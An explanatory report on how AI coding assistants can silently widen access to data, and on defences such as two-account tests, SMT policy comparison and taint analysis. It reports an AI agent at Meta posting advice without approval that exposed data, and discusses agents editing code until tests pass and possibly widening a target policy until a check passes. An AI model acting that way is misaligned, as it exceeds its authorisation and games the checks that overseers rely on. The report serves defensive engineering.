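| A visitor who hasn't logged in gets turned away | pass | pass |
| Ada asks for an invoice that doesn't exist and gets "not found" | pass | pass |
| Ada asks for Ben's invoice and gets "not found" | pass | fail |

Only the last row, a two-account test, reveals the missing filter. It takes three lines to write:

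```python
def test_customer_cannot_open_anothers_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, "ada")
    assert client.get("/invoices/1042").status_code == 404
```

The definition of widening explains why the other tests are no help. Let $T$ be the set of requests that the tests expect to succeed. If a change only widens access, it never turns an allowed request into a denied one:

$$P_{\text{old}}(q) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\text{new}}(q) = \text{allow} \quad \text{for every } q \in T$$

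So the change still allows every request in $T$ that succeeded before, no matter how many more people it lets in. A test that expects a denial can catch widening only if it sends a request that was denied before the change and is allowed after it. The login test expects a denial, but both versions of the endpoint deny its request.

The definition by recipients has the same problem. A test that checks that the endpoint returns the right total will pass whether the response contains two fields or twenty. Row-level security is just as easy to lose without noticing, because a developer who turns it off and opens the application as Ada still sees Ada's invoices.

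This means the tests catch access checks that are too strict but not ones that are too loose. If a check stops a customer's own invoice from loading, a test fails and the agent loosens the check. An agent that keeps editing until every test passes will therefore fix the overly strict checks and leave the loose ones in place.

Benchmark results fit this account. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, nearly all attempts at invoice-type tasks worked, but only about a fifth also kept users out of each other's records. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. For an experiment on copying, the researchers needed web backends that worked but were insecure, so they took 14 application designs with authorization tests, each in four programming frameworks, and removed the protection against incorrect authorization.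 All 56 altered backends still passed their full sets of functionality tests. This shows that detailed functionality tests can miss a removed check, but not how often that happens in ordinary projects, because the team deliberately built these backends to pass.

The imbalance continues after the application is released. Shen and colleagues point out that users complain when software denies them access but rarely notice or report that they can see too much.

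### Copying flaws from nearby code

A coding agent usually reads other parts of a project before writing code, to learn how its developers do things. If the endpoint for receipts has no owner filter, an agent asked to add an endpoint for credit notes may copy the existing one and omit the filter too. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy such flaws by giving them identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

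The first experiment used 24 application designs from AutoBaxBench, each in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. An agent had to write a new backend in a folder next to up to five finished ones. The new backend didn't depend on its neighbors, and the instructions didn't mention them. Each neighbor had a secure version and an insecure version, and the researchers also ran every task with no neighbors. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), and counted the backends that worked and were secure.

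Insecure neighbors lowered this score by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with no neighbors. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbors raised the score by 4.4 points on average, so the gap between secure and insecure neighbors was 7.8 points. The effect was small and inconsistent when the neighbors' flaws were of types that couldn't occur in the new backend. This suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns rather than becoming less careful in general.

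The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code where developers had once made a memory-safety error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and asked the agent to fill it in. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard in only one task of each pair. An attempt counted as secure if the program built and survived an input known to trigger the original error.

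The effect was far larger in this experiment. The share of secure attempts was on average 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure. All five agents, including the newly added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse by at least 25 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 91% to 42%.

Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at a task from OpenSC, a smart card project, show how this happens. The task involved building a file path and adding two bytes to the end of it. In both attempts, the agent searched the project, found a file for another type of card that did the same thing, and wrote that it would reuse that logic. In the secure version of the project, that file first checked that the path had room for two more bytes. The agent copied the check along with the rest, and the program ran the test without crashing. In the insecure version, the file lacked the check, so the agent's code lacked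 it too, and the program crashed.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger in C and C++ because those tasks require reading the surrounding code, whereas the backends could be written from their descriptions alone. Adding an endpoint to an existing billing application falls between the two. Like the C and C++ tasks, it depends on existing code, in this case the application's database models and login system, but the likely flaw is a missing owner check.

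The developer's instructions change how much the agent copies. The next table shows the difference in secure attempts between the two versions of the C and C++ projects.

| Extra instruction | Gap, across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

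The common instruction to follow house style made the copying worse. In the backend experiment, it doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighboring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A warning about existing bugs removed Claude Opus 5's loss in the same experiment, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with it than with no instruction. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code, compared with the house style instruction. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling which parts were safe to copy.

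None of this is strong evidence about access control. The C and C++ tasks all concern memory safety. Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) appears only in the backend experiment, where 56 of the 96 tasks test for it. When the researchers introduced one type of flaw at a time into the neighboring code, incorrect authorization wasn't among the three types with the largest increases, which were poorly protected passwords, access to files outside a permitted folder, and cross-site scripting.

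Copying correct code can also widen access. An endpoint without an owner filter is right in the billing team's shared tool, but the same lines in the customers' part of the application would expose everyone's records. The code that Sun and colleagues showed the agents was already insecure in its original place, so their results don't cover this case. Cleaning up flawed code wouldn't prevent this kind of exposure.

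The researchers asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to review their own insecure C and C++ code for bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, although they had rarely mentioned it unprompted. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally flawed code in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given afterwards don't prove what caused the choice, but the controlled comparison also suggests that the agents copied the flaws.

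A review step after writing therefore looks worthwhile, and Sun and colleagues recommend one. But the 69.9% is hard to apply to access control. The researchers asked for reviews only of code that had the flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents would report bugs in sound code. Also, anyone who knows C can see a missing length check, but a reviewer can't tell whether a missing owner filter is a flaw without knowing whether the invoices have owners.

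Sun and colleagues also warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next change. Their experiments cover only a single change, so they didn't observe this cycle. They did find that the effect on backends was larger with five neighbors than with one, as such a cycle would require.

### When the project doesn't contain the policy

In the copying experiments, the agents had enough information to write secure code. The researchers checked this for the C and C++ tasks, and some of the backend descriptions were quite explicit. For example, the description of an application that stores text templates specified that users can list the templates they own or that are marked public. Real requests often include much less detail.

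A developer might report that some users get "not found" on invoices. At one company, those users might be accountants whom the customers have hired, and the contract entitles them to see the invoices. At another, they might be people who used to work for the customers and still have their logins. The code, the error and the request can be identical at both companies, but only the first company should change the code to widen access. A more capable assistant with the same information would be no better at telling the two cases apart.

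This puts a floor under the error rate. Suppose that, given everything the assistant can see, the wider access is authorized with probability $p$. If the assistant has to choose between making the change and leaving the code as it is, its chance of being wrong is at least

$$\min(p,\, 1-p)$$

If the change is authorized with probability $p = 0.7$, the best the assistant can do is make it every time, which exposes data without authorization in 30% of cases. To do better, the assistant needs more evidence from a document, another part of the project or the developer.

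An incident at Meta in March 2026 may be an example. Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an agent acting without approval led to the exposure of sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, an engineer used an agent to analyze it, and the agent posted an answer on its own. A second employee followed the advice, and systems holding the data stayed open to unauthorized staff for nearly two hours (over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*). Meta reportedly rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

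Meta confirmed only that an incident took place, and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder reports that Meta's spokesperson also said there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access, but Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* attributes this to an unnamed source.

These accounts don't describe the advice, so we can only infer that the agent didn't know the intended access policy. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) calls the advice inaccurate, based on a report in The Verge, but inaccurate advice can have many causes. Still, an agent answering a forum question would probably know little about who was supposed to have access to the systems involved.

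Meta also replied that a human could have made the same mistake. That's fair, since administrators often grant too much access. However, a colleague who works on the system may know who should have access to it, or at least whom to ask. The incident shows that limiting an agent's own permissions isn't enough to prevent such exposure. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted its output.

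Someone who builds an application by vibe coding may never have decided who should be able to read each table in its database. The assistant still has to write the code, and whatever access that code allows becomes the policy until somebody notices. Engadget reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed user information because of an oversight in its vibe-coded platform.

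## Comparing an old access policy with a new one

Some access rules are written down. A company that stores files with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls who can reach them by writing policies, which are short documents in a language made for that purpose. Coding assistants edit these policies too, for example when an application fails with an "access denied" error. Because the rules are explicit, a tool can compare the versions before and after an edit and work out whether the edit widens access, without knowing what the company intended.

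### From a policy to a formula

Suppose the billing application keeps its PDF files in a storage bucket called `billing-files`, with folders for invoices, credit notes and payroll. The customer support team can read the invoices. They now need the credit notes as well but get an error, and a developer asks a coding assistant to fix it. The assistant edits one line of the bucket's policy. These are the two versions, with AWS's long identifiers shortened:

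```
OLD   "Effect": "Allow",  "Principal": "support",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "billing-files/invoices/*"

NEW   "Effect": "Allow",  "Principal": "support",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "billing-files/*"
```

A policy is a list of statements like this one. Each statement gives an effect (allow or deny), principals, actions and resources, and can add conditions, such as the network addresses that requests must come from. An asterisk stands for any string of characters. AWS denies a request unless a statement allows it, and a matching deny statement overrides any allow statement.

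In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, an AWS tool that turns policies into logical formulas. A formula has one variable for each part of a request: $p$ for the principal, $a$ for the action, $r$ for the resource, and more for any conditions. It is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

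$$[\![P]\!] = \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} [\![S]\!]\Big) \wedge \neg\Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} [\![S]\!]\Big)$$

In words, at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does. An asterisk at the end of a resource becomes a test of how the resource's name begins. The two versions of the bucket's policy therefore become

$$\text{Old}: \; p = \texttt{support} \,\wedge\, a = \texttt{GetObject} \,\wedge\, r \text{ begins with } \texttt{billing-files/invoices/}$$

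$$\text{New}: \; p = \texttt{support} \,\wedge\, a = \texttt{GetObject} \,\wedge\, r \text{ begins with } \texttt{billing-files/}$$

The edit widens access if some request satisfies $\text{New} \wedge \neg\text{Old}$. The principal and action are the same in both versions, so only the resource can make the difference:

$$p = \texttt{support} \,\wedge\, a = \texttt{GetObject} \,\wedge\, r \text{ begins with } \texttt{billing-files/} \,\wedge\, r \text{ doesn't begin with } \texttt{billing-files/invoices/}$$

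An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula like this true. Here it might return the principal `support`, the action `GetObject` and the resource `billing-files/a`. The new policy allows that request and the old one denied it, so the edit widens access. The bucket may not contain a file called `a`, because the solver searches possible names rather than the bucket's contents. But every file in the payroll folder also fits the formula.

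If the solver instead proves that no values fit, the edit adds no access. That proof covers every possible request, which testing cannot do.

The reverse comparison, $\text{Old} \wedge \neg\text{New}$, finds any access that the edit took away. In this case there is none, because every name that begins with `billing-files/invoices/` also begins with `billing-files/`. The two answers together give one of four verdicts:

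| Does the new policy allow anything the old one denied? | Does it deny anything the old one allowed? | The new policy is |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

An edit with the verdict "incomparable" still widens access, even if it removes far more than it adds. Zelkova can also return "unknown" when it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time. This is rare in practice. Wildcards make the problem very hard in theory, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions in under 160 milliseconds.

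Comparing policies this way predates Zelkova. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, built Margrave, a tool that uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver to list the requests whose outcome differs between two versions of a policy. In their example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight changes that granted access, four of which involved external grades, which only faculty should assign. Margrave could list these changes without anyone writing that rule down beforehand, but a person still had to read the list and notice the problem.

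### When the text is misleading

A developer could also read the two versions, and for the bucket policy that would be enough. Deny statements make policies harder to compare by reading. Suppose the assistant had allowed `billing-files/*` and added a second statement denying everything outside `billing-files/invoices/*`. The text would now mention the whole bucket, but support could read exactly what it could before.

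People often fail to recognize that two policies that look different allow the same requests. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, showed 41 software engineers and graduate students such a pair. Working from the raw text, only 43.9% correctly answered that no new paths had become accessible. With a tool that described the difference in access, 95.1% did. Everyone worked from the raw text first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though the researchers calculate that it is unlikely to explain most of it.

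The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Backes and colleagues give the example of a message queue whose policy accepts messages only from one named source. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source now passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. A reviewer who doesn't know the prefix could miss the change because the condition still names the right source.

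### AWS's check for new access

AWS customers can compare an old policy with a new one using IAM Access Analyzer, a service for examining permissions. The service is built on Zelkova, according to SoS-VO's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), the abstract of a talk about it. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the check takes three inputs: the existing policy, the new policy, and the policy type, which is either identity (for users and roles) or resource (for things like buckets). It returns PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if it "might allow new access".

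A FAIL comes with reasons that can point to particular statements, but the response has no field for an example request. For the bucket edit, the developer would learn which statement to look at but would have to work out that it exposes payroll.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the check on a policy that lets people start and stop a virtual machine only if a tag on the machine names them as its owner. The new version drops that condition, and the check returns FAIL. This is the same mistake as deleting the owner filter from the invoice endpoint, but here a tool can catch it without being told who should own what.

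AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes two related checks that don't need an old policy for comparison. One fails any policy that grants permissions on a given list, such as permission to switch off audit logs. The other fails any policy that can make a resource public.

"Public" needs a definition. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes a related safeguard that blocks public policies. The safeguard treats a policy as public if it admits more than 16,777,216 network addresses ($2^{24}$), the size of the largest block that a single organization owns. This applies even if the policy admits only users named Bob, because AWS doesn't assign usernames and so doesn't treat one as proof of identity. On 700,000 real policies, the check took less than three seconds in 99.999%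 of cases.

A company can also compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy that sets an upper limit on access. In AWS's walkthrough, the reference policy forbids passing certain powerful roles to other services. A fixed limit catches gradual growth in access. If a tool compares each version only with the one before it, small approved changes can add up to access that nobody would have approved in a single change.

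### Measuring how much access grew

The check for new access returns FAIL both when a change adds one accountant to the invoice folder and when it opens the whole bucket to the internet. A developer who sees the same result for both will soon stop paying attention to it.

Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, measure the difference by counting. Their tool, Quacky, builds the same formulas but uses a solver that counts the requests that fit:

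$$\text{growth} = \big|\,[\![P_{\text{new}}]\!] \wedge \neg[\![P_{\text{old}}]\!]\,\big|$$

The count would be infinite without a limit on the length of names. With names of up to 20 characters, a policy for reading all of a company's storage covers $2.50 \times 10^{36}$ more possible files than a policy for a single bucket. The single-bucket policy covers $1.05 \times 10^{20}$ more than a policy for two files.

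These numbers rank policies by size, but a bigger number doesn't always mean more harm. In December 2021, AWS meant to add harmless permissions to the policy for its own support systems but accidentally included permission to read customers' stored files. A bot posted the change on GitHub, where users spotted the problem. A yes-or-no check would have flagged the corrected policy too, because it also allowed more than the original. Counting requests isn't much better, because it gives reading a file the same weight as reading its settings. In the tool's model of the incident, the faulty policy allowed $2.22 \times 10^{205}$ requests and the corrected one $1.78 \times 10^{205}$, only 20% fewer. The original allowed $4.09 \times 10^{138}$, which is negligible by comparison, so about 80% of the growth came from permissions that AWS meant to add.

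Counting real files is more informative, and Eiers and colleagues note that their method can do this if someone supplies a list of the files. If `billing-files` holds 1,000 invoices, 50 credit notes and 300 payslips, the assistant's edit gives the support team access to 350 more files, of which they needed 50.

A description of the new access can be even more useful. PolicySummarizer, the tool in the study by Vatsa and colleagues, first derives an exact pattern for the names of the newly accessible resources. This pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model shortens it. The tool then calculates how closely the short pattern matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. In tests on 340 pairs of policies where the edit had added access, the model's version was exactly right in 87.6% of cases and almost entirely wrong in 7.4%. Without this check,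 developers would have been shown a false description in that 7.4% of cases.

### Policies that are already too broad

Comparing a new policy with an old one can reveal only access that the old one didn't allow. If the old policy already let an application do anything with any bucket, no later edit to its storage permissions can count as new access.

Such policies are common. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications that run on AWS as small separate functions (1,293 in all). They worked out which permissions each application needed from the AWS operations its code calls, then compared these with the permissions in its policy. The median application needed one permission and had nine, and 47.7% of applications had more than they needed. Wildcards appeared in the action lists of 23.3% of applications, and 44.9% had a statement that applied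 to every resource in the account. Most applications (88.6%) used one policy for all their functions, so a function that only lists records might also be able to delete them.

The study probably overstates the excess somewhat, because the analysis misses calls that go through some third-party libraries. Still, when the researchers reduced permissions for a few of the applications, they found only one function that broke. They didn't record whether people or assistants wrote the policies. They also looked at only one version of each, so the figures don't show how often an edit widens access.

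Language models have a weak record with these policies. Vatsa and colleagues gave models 587 AWS policies, with 20 requests for each, and asked which requests the policy would allow. Half of the correct answers were "allow", so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models scored between 59.1% and 67.9%. The best, Grok 3, is from early 2025, and current models are probably better. But a solver gives an exact answer in a fraction of a second, so an assistant has little reason to rely on its own reading.

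GPT-4, a model from 2023, also did badly at writing policies from loose descriptions. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had it write 47 policies from short plain-English descriptions and compared each with the policy that the description came from. Most allowed some requests that the original denied and denied some that it allowed. The researchers found that the policies were too broad because the descriptions were imprecise. When they wrote the same requirements in a structured form, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, GPT-4 did much better. That suggests the vague wording caused much of the trouble, and developers would give a newer model the same vague wording.

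### Access that the policy doesn't show

Comparing two policy documents misses changes made elsewhere. If an administrator attaches an existing policy to another role, or adds someone to a group that the policy already covers, more people gain access but the policy's text stays the same. AWS also combines several types of policy when it decides on a request, so one policy can grant access that another still blocks. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* describes a tool that analyzes these types together.

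The check's largest gap is that it doesn't cover application code. The billing application reads invoices from its database with its own credentials, which must work for every customer's records. A line of Python filters the invoices by owner to keep customers' records separate. If an assistant deletes that line, no policy changes, so the check has nothing to compare. Fisler and colleagues warned in 2005 that rules written into programs end up scattered across the code, and that reasoning about them requires reasoning about the whole program.

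Developers can avoid part of this problem by moving the rules out of the code. Cedar is a policy language from Amazon that applications can use for their own authorization. In Cedar, the invoice rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"viewInvoice", resource)
when { resource.account == principal.account };
```

If an edit removes the second line's condition, a solver can find the difference. *Cedar* (2024), the paper on the language's design, explains that the analysis returns a request and sample data on which the two versions disagree. Here that would be a customer from one account and an invoice from another, which is enough for a developer to write a two-account test. Cedar also leaves out features that would make the analysis unreliable. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) says that when the solver finds no difference, the two sets of policies are guaranteed to be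 equivalent.

The guarantee covers only the policies. The endpoint still has to call Cedar for a decision before it returns the invoice, and an assistant can delete that call as easily as it can delete a filter.

### Running the check before proposing an edit

An assistant could run a comparison whenever it edits a policy file. It has both versions, since the old one is in the project's history, and AWS's check can compare them without deploying either. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe Access Analyzer as working only on deployed policies, but AWS says developers can run these checks on their own machines. In AWS's walkthrough, the checks run when a developer opens a pull request, and the result appears there as a comment. An assistant could run them earlier, before the developer sees the edit.

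A FAIL is hard to act on because the check doesn't determine whether access should have grown. The support team was supposed to get the credit notes, so even a perfect fix fails. Access Analyzer leaves this judgment to people. According to SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, another talk abstract, it finds what a policy allows, and customers indicate which of those findings they intended. AWS instructs users of its policy editor who don't want to grant new access to revise the policy until the check finds none. An assistant that followed these instructions automatically would remove the support team's access to the credit notes.

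A better comparison would allow for what the developer asked. The assistant could write the request as a small policy of its own, here "support may read `billing-files/credit-notes/*`", and have the solver look for access that neither the old policy nor the request explains:

$$[\![\text{New}]\!] \wedge \neg\big([\![\text{Old}]\!] \vee [\![\text{Asked}]\!]\big)$$

Opening the whole bucket fails this test because the payroll files satisfy the formula. Adding only the credit notes folder passes. A second query, $[\![\text{Asked}]\!] \wedge \neg[\![\text{New}]\!]$, confirms that the support team can now read every credit note. The first query catches only access that is too wide, so the second checks for access that is too narrow. Functionality tests tend to catch only access that is too narrow.

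The result of the check then depends on the policy labeled "Asked". If the assistant writes it too broadly, a bad edit will pass, and GPT-4's results with loose descriptions show how easily that could happen. An assistant that can revise this policy after a failed check could also widen it until the edit passes. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system where a model writes Cedar policies and a solver checks them. The system avoids this problem by calculating the target from reviewed material and locking it before the model starts. For a small edit, the developer could review a one-line statement such as "Support may read the credit notes", which is much easier to check than the policy itself.

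When the solver finds unexplained access, the assistant can use the example request to narrow its edit. *Quantitative policy repair for access control on the cloud* (2023) presents a method that automates some of this work. The method takes an overly broad policy, a limit on how permissive it can be and a list of requests that must keep working, then tightens the policy step by step. If unexplained access remains, or the solver returns "unknown", the assistant can at least tell the developer which files are affected.

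## Tracing where data goes with taint analysis

Taint analysis follows data through application code, so it can catch leaks that comparing policies can't, such as a new line that writes customers' details to a log.

### How marks spread

A taint analysis needs lists of sources, sinks, and sanitizers. Sources are the places where the tracked data first appears, sinks are the places it shouldn't reach, and sanitizers are functions that make it safe. The analysis marks data at each source, copies the mark to anything computed from that data, and removes the mark at a sanitizer. When marked data reaches a sink, the analysis raises an alert.

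Let $T(v)$ be the set of marks on a variable $v$. After an assignment `x = e`, where the expression $e$ uses the variables $y_1, \dots, y_k$,

$$T(x) = T(y_1) \cup \dots \cup T(y_k)$$

If `email` is marked, then `message = "Sent to " + email` marks `message` too. Setting `message = ""` afterwards removes the mark, because the new value doesn't depend on any marked variable. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where ordinary analysis follows `x` but not `y`, and taint analysis follows both.

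Function calls are harder because the code that matters is somewhere else. Facebook's *Pysa*, an article about a tool that the company (now Meta) built for Python, describes how the tool summarizes each function. It works out whether the function returns data from a source, and which of its parameters eventually reach a sink. Functions call other functions, so this takes several rounds. In simplified form, the rule for a call `x = f(a1, ..., an)` is

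$$T(x) = S_f \cup \bigcup_{i \in \text{Pass}(f)} \big(T(a_i) \setminus C_f\big)$$

Here $S_f$ is the set of marks from sources inside the function, $\text{Pass}(f)$ lists the parameters whose data can reach the result, and $C_f$ is the set of marks that the function removes. The tool also alerts if a marked argument goes into a parameter that leads to a matching sink. In a method call such as `user.to_dict()`, the object `user` counts as an argument.

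When a function belongs to an outside library whose code Pysa can't read, Pysa assumes that marks on the arguments carry over to the result, according to its documentation, Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*. This makes Pysa less likely to miss a leak but causes some false alarms.

Taken together, these rules turn a program into a graph, with expressions and statements as nodes and possible flows between them as edges. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, define the analysis as a search of this graph. It looks for a path $v_1, \dots, v_k$ with

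$$v_1 \in \text{Sources}, \qquad v_k \in \text{Sinks}, \qquad v_i \notin \text{Sanitizers} \;\text{ for every } i$$

### Where the analysis loses track

The graph misses some data flows. Suppose one part of the billing application saves a customer's email address to the database, and a nightly job reads it back and puts it in a spreadsheet. The two pieces of code share no variable, so the analysis doesn't connect the write to the read. Developers can work around this by marking the database column itself as a source, so that the analysis tracks the data from every read.

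Calls between services cause a similar problem. Pysa analyzes only the code in the application's repository and in folders that developers have listed. If the application sends an invoice to a separate notification service, Pysa stops tracking the invoice at the network call. A cautious team can make that call a sink, but the analysis still won't show what the other service does with the invoice.

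Reflection, in which a program chooses at run time which code to load or call, can hide a data flow completely. In one of Facebook's examples, a program loads Python's `os` module by passing its name as a string, then uses it to run a command taken from a request. Pysa misses this serious flaw because it doesn't identify the loaded module. An ordinary method call can also be ambiguous without type information. If `x` might be a bird or an airplane, the tool can't determine which version of `fly` will run in `x.fly()`.

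Taint analysis can lose track of data even in everyday code. Semgrep, another static analyzer, loses track of a value when a program adds it to a set and later takes it out, unless someone has written a rule to specify that `s.add(x)` puts `x` into `s`. Taint analysis can also miss information revealed through conditions. If the application logs "corporate customer" whenever an email address ends in a company's name, the log reveals something about the address even though no part of the address flows into it.

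### Untrusted data coming in, sensitive data going out

Taint analysis is mainly used to trace untrusted input to dangerous operations (injection analysis) and sensitive data to people who might not be allowed to have it (privacy analysis).

| | Injection analysis | Privacy analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | text that a user typed into a form | a customer's email field |
| Sink | a database command | a response, a log or an outside company |
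| Sanitizer | code that stops the text from altering the command | code that removes or masks the address |

The same data can be both untrusted and sensitive. Pyre's documentation gives the example of browser cookies, which users can tamper with and which may be too sensitive to log. A sanitizer that addresses one risk may not address the other. Escaping the special characters in an email address makes it safe to show on a web page, but the escaped text still reveals the customer's address. If a team tells Pysa that the escaping function clears every mark, Pysa will also stop reporting escaped addresses that end up in a log. The documentation therefore recommends making sanitizers as specific as possible.

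Privacy analysis is the kind of taint analysis that detects when data reaches new recipients. (Injection can expose data too, since an altered database command might return everyone's invoices.) It is also harder to set up, because the tool has to identify which data is sensitive. According to *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023), the check for sensitive data in logs in CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, uses handwritten text patterns to find variables with sensitive-sounding names. GitHub's *Module HeuristicNames* lists patterns for passwords, certificates, account information and private data. A column named `notes` could contain all of these without matching any pattern. Teams can add their own sources of sensitive data, such as a particular field, through the extension points in GitHub's *Module CleartextLoggingCustomizations*.

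### A debugging line, before and after

Suppose the billing application has an endpoint that emails a customer another copy of an invoice:

```python
@app.post("/invoices/<int:number>/resend")
@login_required
def resend_invoice(number):
    user = current_user
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        id=number, account_id=user.account_id).first_or_404()
    mailer.send(user.email, invoice.summary())
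    return "sent"
```

Some copies never arrive, and a developer asks the assistant to find out why. Just before the call to `mailer.send`, the assistant adds two lines:

```python
    details = user.to_dict()
    logger.info("resending invoice: %s", details)
```

The `to_dict` method is in another file and returns the whole user record:

```python
    def to_dict(self):
        return {"id": self.id, "name": self.name, "email": self.email}
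```

The team made the email field a source and listed web responses, the email provider and the log as sinks. The analysis marks `self.email` inside `to_dict`. The dictionary contains that value, so the method's summary records that `to_dict` returns marked data. The call rule then passes the mark to `details`, and the next line sends `details` to the log.

The analysis runs once on the old code and once on the new:

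| Where the email address goes | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| the customer's own account page | yes | yes |
| the email provider, through `mailer.send` | yes | yes |
| the log, through `to_dict` and `details` | no | yes |

If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of source-sink pairs found in the two runs, the new flows are

$$F_{\text{new}} \setminus F_{\text{old}} = \{(\texttt{User.email},\ \text{log})\}$$

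This is the recipient-based definition of widening, with sinks in place of recipients. The assistant gets one alert showing the path from the email field to the log. It can replace `details` with `user.id`, delete the line that calls `to_dict`, and run the analysis again. The developer can still tell which customer had the problem, and the email address no longer reaches the log.

Whether a real tool catches this depends on how it treats a record that contains one sensitive field. Pysa handles the opposite case, where the whole object is marked, by assuming that everything inside it is marked too. A change to CodeQL proposed on GitHub lets its logging check look inside objects that reach a log. The change produced new alerts in Railsgoat, a practice application with deliberate security flaws.

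### Why comparing two runs gives fewer alerts

A working application sends personal data to many places on purpose. If the billing application already has 80 such flows, a full list after the edit contains 81, and the developer has to find the new one. Comparing the results from before and after the edit leaves only that one. It also removes many false alarms, because a false alarm about code that the edit didn't affect will normally appear in both runs.

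The comparison also drops flows that were already wrong. It can miss new exposure, too, when it compares pairs of field and destination. If another endpoint already logs email addresses, the pair of email field and log isn't new, so the comparison stays empty even if the assistant's line logs the addresses of thousands more customers. Comparing individual log statements would catch this but would produce more alerts.

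Commercial tools use cruder versions of the comparison. According to GitHub's *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023), its scanner used to show every alert unique to the proposed version, even those unrelated to the developer's changes. Since March 2023 it has shown only alerts on the lines that changed. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* explains that developers can still open the full list separately.

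However, a change can create a data flow that triggers an alert on an old line. Suppose an application logs `user.to_dict()`, which returns only an ID and a name. If an assistant adds the email field to `to_dict`, every existing line that logs the result starts to leak email addresses. CodeQL would raise the alert at the log line, which the edit didn't touch, so the developer probably wouldn't see it in the pull request.

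Semgrep's *How to trigger diff-aware scans* describes a closer match to the method above, in which the tool scans the code before and after a chosen baseline and reports only new findings. But according to Semgrep's glossary, these scans consider only the files that changed and can't follow data from one file to another. They would miss the debugging line because `to_dict` is in a file that the assistant didn't edit. To catch it, the team would also have to list the result of `to_dict` as a source.

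An example in Facebook's article shows why it matters to follow data across files. An engineer speeds up a profile page by loading the user and the user's pictures at the same time instead of one after the other. The picture-loading code used to receive an ID that the application had already looked up safely. After the change, it receives raw text from the request, which makes an injection attack possible in a file the engineer never touched. Pysa could report the new flow before the change goes live.

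### Tools that use fixed rules

Researchers in this area most often use two analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, for comparison. CodeQL builds a data-flow graph and runs queries on it. A query can stay within one function, which is fast, or follow data through the whole program, which takes longer and needs a more specific list of sources and sinks. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes Semgrep as lighter because it mainly matches patterns in a program's structure. Its taint mode also tracks data within a function or method.

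Meta runs its two tools, Zoncolan and Pysa, on its own code. Zoncolan came first and analyzes more than 100 million lines of Hack, the company's variant of PHP. Pysa uses the same algorithms and some of the same code to analyze Python, including the millions of lines behind Instagram. Both tools can be used for privacy checks as well as security checks. For example, Meta has used Pysa to check that developers properly use the internal frameworks that protect user data.

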